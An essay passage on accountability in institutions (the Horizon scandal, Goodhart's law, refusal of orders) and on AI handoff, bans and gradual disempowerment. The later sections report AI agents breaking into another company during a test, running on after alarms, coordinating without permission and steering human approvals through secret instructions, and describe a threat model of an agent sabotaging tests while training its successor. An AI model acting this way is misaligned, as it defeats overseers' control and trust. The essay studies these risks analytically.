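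One response to both problems is to hold the institution itself responsible. Philip Pettit, who argues that some groups are agents, uses the ferry as an example. The official inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. But the manslaughter case against it collapsed in 1990, because English law then required a senior individual whose guilt could count as the company's. Pettit thinks a company should answer for harm it could have prevented by organising its work better, even if no individual deserves the full blame. Otherwise people could escape responsibility by dividing a harmful task among themselves. Parliament moved in this direction in 2007, with a law that lets courts convict a company of manslaughter for gross failures in how its managers ran it.

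Critics reply that this lets individuals escape responsibility. Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the managers who caused the harm may have left with their bonuses. Thompson also opposes shifting the blame to the group. He would ask whether each official contributed to the result, whether they knew or should have known what would happen, and whether they could have acted differently. The managers who refused the warning light could be held responsible for that decision without being blamed for all 193 deaths.

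These positions are compatible, and adopting both has a practical advantage. If only the guilty manager is penalized, the company can dismiss that person and keep the practice. Penalizing only the company leaves the manager free to do the same thing in the next job.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office escaped both kinds of responsibility for about twenty years. The state owns it, but independent postmasters run most of its branches under contract. From about September 1999, the Post Office gave them Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually made the postmaster pay the difference.

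Sometimes the calculation was wrong. At the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015, an £8,000 cash transfer seemed not to go through, so the postmaster pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times and reported a £24,000 loss that had never happened.

Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales based on Horizon's figures. Public prosecutors did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Many thousands more were held responsible for losses that did not exist.

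Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. He is also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known this, although the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He has promised to set out the evidence in a later volume. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The prosecutions in England and Wales stopped that autumn, but the Post Office defended Horizon for another six years.

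The error lasted even though postmasters had complained almost from the beginning. Each postmaster saw only one branch, and many later said that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. They lacked the common knowledge that Glen Weyl thinks people need before they can act together. The Post Office could compare the complaints, but it was also the supposed victim seeking the money, the investigator and the prosecutor. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

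Guilty pleas then made the error harder to see. Prosecutors often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Williams explains that a competent lawyer would have warned the accused that a theft conviction would probably mean prison, while admitting false accounting probably wouldn't. Innocent people therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty to false accounting, and each plea looked like more proof that Horizon was right.

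The Post Office also fought its critics. It spent more than £100 million of taxpayers' money trying to stop postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2015 it dismissed the independent investigators Second Sight. In the High Court, Mr Justice Fraser found "a simple institutional obstinacy", as Computer Weekly reported, and compared the Post Office's position to a belief that the Earth is flat.

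Horizon worked as an accountability sink, because a manager could tell a postmaster that the computer showed a loss and that the contract required payment. It was also a case of many hands, since an investigator could rely on the computer, a prosecutor on the investigator, and a judge on the guilty plea. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. In a statement of apology from the Post Office (2025), its present chair said that "lots of people made choices over two decades". This is surely true, but a postmaster can't learn from it which choices mattered or who made them.

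People outside the organisation ended the scandal. In 2009 *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven postmasters. One of them, Alan Bates, founded an alliance of victims the same year, and about 555 people eventually sued together. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Fraser accepted the postmasters' main arguments in two High Court judgments, the second being *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). The Post Office had agreed to pay £58 million, but most of it went on legal costs. Courts quashed the first convictions in 2020. In January 2024 more than ten million people watched a television drama about the case, and public anger pushed Parliament to pass a law in May that quashed most of the others.

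So far, Williams has published only the volume on human impact and compensation. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon, and he considers the link a real possibility but makes no definite finding. He condemns the conduct of individuals and of "the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions". The law forbids an inquiry like his from deciding whether anyone is guilty of a crime or liable for damages. In July 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) described the other five volumes as "still some months away". Everyone he criticises in them has a right to see the criticism and respond before he publishes them.

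Individual punishment is further off. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives have interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects. The police said earlier in 2026 that they would need 210 investigators to have the files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, but they now have 135.

Claimants had received about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government pays this compensation, so taxpayers, including the postmasters themselves, bear much of the cost. Holding the institution responsible has compensated victims but has not yet punished anybody who made the decisions.

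### Delegation and targets

The public owned the Post Office but did not run it. Voters relied on ministers, who relied on executives, who relied on Fujitsu. Relying on others in this way creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. In economics, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. The agent usually has different interests and knows more about the work, so the principal can't easily tell whether the agent is doing it properly.

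Suppose a town pays a contractor £150 for each pothole it repairs. A lasting repair costs the contractor £100 and a poor one £40, so it gains £60 each time it cheats by doing a poor repair. The two look the same for the first month. If the town digs up one repair in ten to check it, the contractor will expect to lose money by cheating only if the penalty is above £600, because a tenth of £600 is £60. The town could instead inspect half the repairs and set the penalty just above £120.

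The inspector is an agent too, and might take a bribe or skip inspections when it rains. A second inspector could check the first, but the chain has to end with an inspector whom no other inspector checks. Large institutions therefore depend partly on professional pride and honesty. They also depend on people outside the chain, such as a cyclist who hits a pothole, being able to report problems.

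Principals often try to inspect less by rewarding people for raising a number. This leads to the problem behind Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A number may track something valuable while people have little reason to manipulate it. Once their pay or jobs depend on it, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with what the principal wanted.

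At the American bank Wells Fargo, customers who held several products tended to be loyal and profitable, so the bank gave staff demanding targets for the number of products they sold to each customer. Many staff met the targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, perhaps 3.5 million in all. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices by 2016, when regulators fined it $185 million. Most of the accounts brought in little or no money, so staff could meet the target without increasing profit or serving customers honestly.

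A similar mistake may have led to deaths in Afghanistan. A British inquiry is examining allegations that special forces executed unarmed Afghans, including children and detainees, between 2010 and 2013. The Week's *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* reports that several senior officers told closed hearings they had feared the regiment was being "driven by kill counts". The inquiry has not ruled on the allegations. If the officers are right, a number meant to track progress against armed enemies gave soldiers a reason to kill people who were not fighting.

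Using several measures and checking some cases without warning makes manipulation harder. But inspections won't catch people who exploit gaps in the rules, because they are doing nothing illegal. Schneier (2023), in *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, calls this hacking, and his examples include tax loopholes and gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. He adds that the people who benefit from a loophole often have enough power to keep it open. For instance, a legislature whose majority depends on gerrymandering is unlikely to end it.

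### Human members as a safeguard

Supporters of the proposal can reply that every institution contains people who might refuse to do wrong. A ruler's order has no effect until other people pass it on and carry it out. They can refuse, resign or leak the order to a newspaper, and they may fear prosecution if they obey. So if enough of them find an order monstrous, it should fail. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on rulers' need for obedience.

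Rulers have sometimes fallen because people refused to cooperate with them. In March 1920, soldiers opposed to Germany's new republic occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on a general strike, many senior civil servants refused to take his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp held the government buildings but could not govern without their cooperation, and he gave up within five days.

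States have nevertheless found plenty of people to carry out mass killings. In July 1942, Germany was using police reservists under SS command to help control occupied Poland. One unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, was mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. Before it massacred the Jews of Józefów, its commander told the older men that anyone who didn't feel up to the task could step out. About a dozen of almost 500 did so at once. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the men's later testimony in *Ordinary Men* (1992), estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it. The others killed about 1,500 people that day.

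Fear of punishment doesn't explain well why the men took part in the killing. Browning notes that defendants in hundreds of post-war trials could not document one case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He puts more weight on conformity, since a man who refused left the killing to his comrades and risked their contempt.

Members of an institution can make an atrocity worse than their orders require. In July 1937 the Soviet leadership gave each region a quota of supposed enemies to shoot, about 76,000 in total. Regional officials asked for larger quotas, partly to show their zeal, and the secret police shot about 387,000 people under that order alone. Superiors were able to punish the officers who ran the terror, and later had some of them shot, but for disloyalty rather than murder.

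Refusal stopped Kapp and not these killings partly because Kapp needed most of the civil service, while a massacre may need only a few hundred men. If a state has 20,000 police officers and 95% of them refuse to take part, it still has 1,000 who will. A safeguard that relies on conscience therefore works much better against orders that need almost everyone than against orders that need only a willing minority.

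Rulers can also replace those who refuse. When the genocide of the Tutsi began in Rwanda in April 1994, the prefect of Butare, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, largely prevented mass killing in his region for almost two weeks, which gave some people time to flee. The government then dismissed him, and the massacres spread there within days. He was later killed.

Refusal may depend on whether people regard the victims as fellow citizens. In 1943 Bulgarian politicians and church leaders protested against a plan to deport the country's Jews to German death camps. The government backed down, and about 48,000 people survived. But Bulgarian officials had already helped deport more than 11,000 Jews from territory that Bulgaria occupied in Greece and Yugoslavia.

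Human members can still be a safeguard, but this history suggests that their institution has to support them. After the war, West Germany made it illegal for soldiers to obey an order to commit a crime, so a soldier who refuses such an order has legal backing against a commander. It also helps to protect people who leak evidence and to require several independent officials to approve the use of force. Even so, a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. The inquiry into the special forces has heard that officers raised concerns in emails and that earlier investigations ended prematurely.

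### Whether a more capable state would be safer

Many of the improvements that supporters want would help a state do both good and harm. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had one of the best population registers in Europe. It recorded people's addresses and religion, and was useful for ordinary administration, but after the German invasion it helped the occupiers find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians also point to other causes, including the type of occupation government, but members of the Dutch resistance thought the records mattered enough to attack Amsterdam's registry in 1943.

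A weak state is also dangerous, because it can't protect people from militias or bring food to a region where the harvest has failed. Whether a more capable state is safer depends on what it gets better at doing. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the state was very good at collecting grain but very bad at finding out how much had been grown. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, the state took its share based on the inflated figures, and the villages starved. Estimates of the dead range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. Honest reports could have saved millions of people, but a better system for taking grain would have made the famine worse.

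Schneier describes democracy as an information system that collects feedback on how well its decisions work, and says autocracies have no reliable way to do this. In a related argument, the economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, since the press reports hunger early and rulers who ignore it can lose office.

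Democracy mainly protects people whose anger can hurt the government. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 under Britain, a democracy in which they had no vote. Democracies also ignore some of their own citizens. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) write in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that democratic bureaucracies were open to complaints in theory but often disregarded inconvenient ones, especially from marginalised groups. In authoritarian states, anyone who went beyond passive resistance was likely to meet brutal force.

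Elections let people remove a government without violence and without proving that it committed a crime. But each voter has to judge thousands of policies with a single vote. Britain held six general elections between the first Horizon prosecutions and the second High Court judgment, and the Post Office was not a deciding issue in any of them. Individual members of Parliament did more, by taking up the complaints of postmasters in their constituencies.

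Courts suit such cases better, because a small group can win without persuading a majority. But courts depend on the evidence in front of them, and British courts convicted the postmasters before vindicating them. Suing is also expensive. The postmasters could afford their case only because an outside investor funded it in return for a share of the money, which is one reason they kept so little of the settlement.

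A free press can tell scattered victims about each other. It can also make a scandal so widely known that politicians can't pretend they haven't heard of it, although in the Horizon case this took almost 15 years. People also have to know how an institution is treating them before they can object. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of "redlining", in which American lenders refused loans in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone who looked at a map could see the discrimination. Later, individual credit scores were harder to contest because rejected applicants could not easily see that they had anything in common.

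Rival institutions, such as opposition parties, regional governments and trade unions, bring money, expertise and a motive to look for a powerful institution's faults. People who leave or expose one institution can also turn to others. An engineer who speaks out against a company needs another employer, and a citizen who exposes a ministry needs a newspaper that the ministry doesn't own.

Elections, courts, newspapers and rival institutions protect people best when they fail independently. If each has a 50% chance of stopping a particular abuse and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If one party appoints the judges, owns the newspapers and controls the rival institutions, all four together may be no more likely to stop the abuse than one alone, and that one may answer to the people responsible for it.

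Germany lost its checks in this way. In March 1933, with Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without its approval. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party, and the government had taken control of the regional states and crushed the trade unions. The courts and newspapers still operated, but soon had little independence. Much of the civil service that had defied Kapp thirteen years earlier worked for the new government.

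Giving a government more power can be safe in one country and dangerous in another, depending on the checks on that power. A tax office that can see every bank account is less worrying if its staff need a judge's permission to search them and the opposition can question its head in public. These checks have to be in place before the government gets the new power, because it could otherwise use that power to prevent them.

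The same concerns apply to machines, although machines have different strengths and weaknesses. Richard Danzig would supervise a learning machine much as he would a newly hired official, but an official has a conscience and a career to lose. Charlie Stross describes companies as slow AIs, but he leaves out how much their slowness helps the people who have to restrain them.

| | Institutions made of people | Machine agents |
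|---|---|---|
| Speed | Major decisions usually take days to years, which gives outsiders time to object | They can act within seconds, with many copies working at once |
| Inspection | Investigators can question witnesses and read files, but members can lie or destroy evidence | Operators can record every action, but often can't tell why a system took it |
| Correction | Voters, courts or owners can change leaders and rules, sometimes only after years of resistance | Operators can change or stop every copy quickly, unless the system evades their control |
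| Punishment | Members can lose money, their reputation or their freedom, though the guilty often escape | The law can punish developers and users, but may have no equivalent threat against the machine |
| Dependence on people | Complete, though a willing minority may be enough to do great harm | They need people for electricity, chips and repairs, but less so as machines take over that work |

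## Whether institutions can do without artificial minds

A government that decides slowly is easier to check, but it also gives impatient officials a reason to turn to machines. Anyone who wants institutions instead of artificial minds has to explain how institutions could do enough of the work that people now expect from AI. Even then, the plan would fail if other countries built the machines anyway, or if the institutions adopted them to keep up.

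### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI systems can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person days. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

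METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails at half of the tasks of that length, which might be acceptable to someone looking for a proof but would be a serious problem for a hospital calculating doses. Still, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI capabilities are doubling about every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow within a year to 128 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work.

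In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous mathematics problem that carries a million-dollar prize. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow of liquid or gas, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can ever break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a proof that a computer could check. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

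Genewein and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as a proof that a flow can break down when an outside force acts on it. The official problem statement allows such a force, so both descriptions may be right, but the version without a force would remain open.

Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI translated Bun, a program of half a million lines, into another programming language in under two weeks, and that an OpenAI model wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. OpenAI warns that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

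No human institution works this fast. The first Polymath project took 37 days to find its proof. But proofs and programs are easy to check, unlike much of an institution's work. Taiwan took four years to settle its rules for Uber because drivers, companies and officials had conflicting interests. AI could have drafted the final rules in a minute, but that would not have made anyone accept them. Clinical trials also take months, whoever designs the drug, because patients need time to recover or fall ill. Institutions without AI would therefore fall furthest behind in fields such as mathematics and software, and less far behind in work that depends on people's consent or on waiting for results.

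AI companies report large changes in their own research too. Pistillo and colleagues write that by November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code the company added to its software. Anthropic also said that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve its work. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day of human work.

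These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude did. The figures also measure activity better than progress. METR assessed Anthropic's research that autumn and, as Pistillo and colleagues summarise it, found that AI was probably helping the company improve its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That effect is big, but much smaller than the share of code might suggest. If writing code had taken half of the researchers' time, automating all of it would only have doubled their speed. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the published assessment leaves out most of the decisive evidence.

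### Whether everyone would stop

Institutions can take the place of artificial minds only if nobody builds those minds. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports more than 800 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Political opponents signed it too, among them Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

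In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. The value of such an offer depends on what the companies want. If each would prefer to stop as long as the others did, they only need proof that everyone has stopped. But if each would prefer to carry on while the others stopped, somebody also has to make cheating unprofitable.

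On 28 July 2026, employees of the largest AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to work with other countries on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,300 people signed. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* explains why they appealed to governments instead of just slowing down. A company whose models fall behind loses customers, investors and staff, so a pause would have to be mandatory for every company and verifiable.

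The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI later called for pacing too. But the campaigner Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, objects that moving more slowly towards superintelligence does not reduce the danger of reaching it. He is right if nobody can ever control such a machine, but a slower pace might save people if safety research could solve the problem with more time.

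The US government can act fast when it wants to. Earlier in 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. But the controls only restricted who could use existing models and didn't stop anyone from building better ones.

Congress has been slower. Five days before the letter, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. That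 comes to $7.3 billion a year, which might not deter a company that expected to dominate the world economy.

The bill also has a gap, because its reporting rules leave out incidents during structured tests and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into another company, Hugging Face. That break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

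In September several politicians proposed outright bans. Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament on the 8th, and Senator Bernie Sanders presented one in the United States on the 23rd. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI. Shortly before, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no progress on any of the three AI bills then under discussion, including Sanders's. World leaders also called for restraint at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed this in *Statement* but said that the situation required practical solutions.

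The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Some states have passed binding laws. California and New York require safety reports from developers, and in September California's governor approved a law on independent organisations that verify AI systems.

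The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, Giella reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and perhaps 31 in the House.

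In late November the Kill Switch Act and Sanders's bill were still in committee. On 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a Democrat was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require companies to disclose how far AI builds its own successors and to let auditors check. These are signs of real political pressure, but no country has yet agreed to stop.

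A ban would also have to keep up with the technology. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Sanders's bill would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations until a federal review process exists, and offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, because methods improve, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was. After three years, developers could match a system at the limit with about a twenty-seventh of the calculations. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and smaller projects are harder to find.

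Even an effective ban would leave today's AI agents in use. Miotti, for example, wants other AI development to continue for defence and economic competitiveness. Institutions would still have to decide how much to rely on AI.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no machine ever tried to seize power. Economies and states serve people as well as they do, it says, because people influence them both deliberately and without trying. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying because these systems can't run without them. About 60% of America's economic output goes to pay workers, and household spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore earn most of their money by selling people what they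 want, and most people can pay because companies need their work.

States also need people to serve as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is a large part of why rulers built schools and extended the vote. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

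The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and the rest from taxes on company profits. A general strike that halves people's contribution costs the government 40% of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI does most of the work and people provide only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs it 5%. A government with automated police would also have less reason to fear that its own forces would side with the strikers, the way much of the German state did against Kapp.

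Competition then pushes institutions to replace people with AI. An insurer that leaves claims checking to AI can charge less than a rival whose staff check every claim, and will probably take the rival's customers. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear one that doesn't. Each manager or minister can have good reasons for giving AI more of the work, and each AI system can do exactly what its owner asks. The argument therefore differs from Bostrom's, because making machines obedient would not solve this problem.

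People might not notice the loss at first. Growth could be rapid, public services could be excellent, and elections could continue as usual while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain them. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and nobody with power would need to care what happened to those people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would move the problem elsewhere. People living on these payments would depend more on a state that no longer needs their work. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence the state, as tobacco companies did for decades.

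Norway is a possible counterexample to the argument about oil money. It has been rich in oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway also taxes its people heavily and employs many of them in its public services, so the state still depends on them. Pensioners are another counterexample, since democracies treat them fairly well although most no longer work. They are safe partly because officials, judges and soldiers would enforce the result if pensioners helped vote a government out. Their position would be weaker if machines did those jobs on a leader's orders.

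Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios like this one include the processes that make each problem worse but leave out those that could slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

Events in 2026 partly support him. Over a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down, and American voters passed dozens of local measures to restrict data centres. Landes notes that those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, but whatever their motives, a data centre that isn't built can't be used to train models. Kulveit and colleagues argue only that resistance gets harder as people lose economic and political leverage, so the two accounts differ mainly about whether people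 will act in time. Jedlička's point makes the outcome less predictable, though not necessarily safer, because a conflict between countries could also speed up the race.

The pressure to adopt AI also varies between institutions. Insurers and armies have rivals, but a country has only one supreme court, and nobody can take a case to a cheaper one abroad. Parliaments and land registries are in a similar position. All three face pressure to cut costs, but they can keep people in charge without losing out to a competitor.

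Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, as supporters of institutional intelligence do. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

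### Handing over decisions at AI companies

The process has gone further inside AI companies than almost anywhere else. Pistillo and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research call it "handoff". A company first lets agents do the work, then lets other agents review it, and finally lets agents decide what to work on and what to release.

Amdahl's rule about sequential work explains the temptation to remove human steps. As machines get faster, those steps take up a larger share of the total time. Anthropic reports that waiting for people takes up about 80% of Claude's working sessions. Removing all the waiting could make each session five times as fast.

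Human review is already rare. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the software flags only one or two records in every thousand, people read roughly one in every one or two million. Software has checked the rest, but it may have the same blind spots as the agents it monitors. If an emergency produced 5,000 alerts, staff would need almost two years to read them at their usual pace.

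Even a prompt response can be slow compared with the speed at which machines work. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the agents kept running for another two and a half hours.

Companies have handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work. People still set the main research priorities and decide whether to release a model. They also approve the results when Claude leads, so Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't support the inference in the paper's summary that decisions about safety and release are increasingly passing to agents.

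A person's approval may not mean much, though. In a recent trial, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen the same option without those instructions, so the size of the effect is unclear. They suggest a good test of whether approval is more than a formality. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto its X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. AI companies could likewise slip bad proposals among their agents' real ones and count how many the staff reject.

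The greatest danger the paper describes is that an agent with the wrong goals could help train its successor to share them, then sabotage the tests that should reveal them. If this cycle repeated, each generation would be more capable than the last and harder to catch. According to the paper, companies expect agents to develop their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. The companies making this forecast are trying to bring it about, but it is still a reason to decide soon which choices must stay with people.

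### Collectives made of machines

Institutional intelligence may also lose its main advantage, that many minds can do more than one. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI agents with roughly human ability could form much better organisations than people can, and that superintelligence might emerge from them.

Their argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information that members can exchange in a given time. If each of a company's 10,000 employees wrote a weekly report of 500 words, the chief executive would need about 350 hours to read one week's reports. Large companies therefore have layers of managers, who each summarise what the layer below has told them. If there were four layers and every summary kept 90% of what mattered, only about 66% would reach the top.

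Today's language models can read several books in seconds, so an AI executive could read every report itself. It might also talk to all its workers at once, so the organisation would need far fewer layers of management. If the workers were AI agents too, the organisation could copy its best one thousands of times.

Genewein and colleagues would count such a collective as superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would also have to finish at least ten times as fast.

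But reading everything doesn't guarantee good judgement. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, like voters who copy one newspaper. Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear how much such a group gains from its size. The agents on MoltBook mostly ignored each other's questions, but the Navier–Stokes result suggests that thousands of agents can achieve a great deal when someone gives them a shared task and organises them well. Agents may also organise themselves, since METR found in August 2026 that many had coordinated without permission.

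Collectives like these would be especially awkward for hybrid institutions, where people and AI both have important roles. The agents could exchange millions of words while a human colleague read one page. Because people would slow the organisation down, companies would be under pressure to remove them, even if they were the only members who would object to a harmful plan. Giving every agent a role and rules, as in institutional alignment, would not remove this pressure.

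### Which dangers the proposal avoids

If every country stopped before anyone built a superintelligent machine, people would avoid the danger that Bostrom describes. This would require inspections, penalties large enough to deter violations, and limits that regulators tighten as methods improve. Only capable public institutions could enforce these measures, so the proposal partly depends on the improvements it is meant to bring about.

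A single country or agency that gives up AI avoids much less. It keeps employees who can refuse an order, and its own software can't quietly take over its decisions. But it remains exposed to machines that others build. A health ministry could do all its work without AI and still lose its hospital records to a foreign AI agent. Protecting the records might require AI, because attackers who use it can find weaknesses much faster than human staff can repair them.

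A more realistic version of the proposal would let institutions use AI but reserve certain decisions and jobs for people. This can preserve human influence if those people have enough time and knowledge to disagree with the AI's output, and if the institution can keep working when they switch the AI off. Some hospitals similarly practise working with paper records in case their computers fail. Where institutions compete, the same rules have to bind all of them, or the ones that comply will lose business.

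Countries could start with the jobs where refusal matters most and competition matters least. A police force that employs human officers won't be overtaken by a rival, so a country could keep this protection without giving up much. Armies are harder, because a government that insists on human soldiers has to worry about a neighbour that doesn't. Keeping soldiers human would probably require an agreement between countries, with inspectors on both sides.
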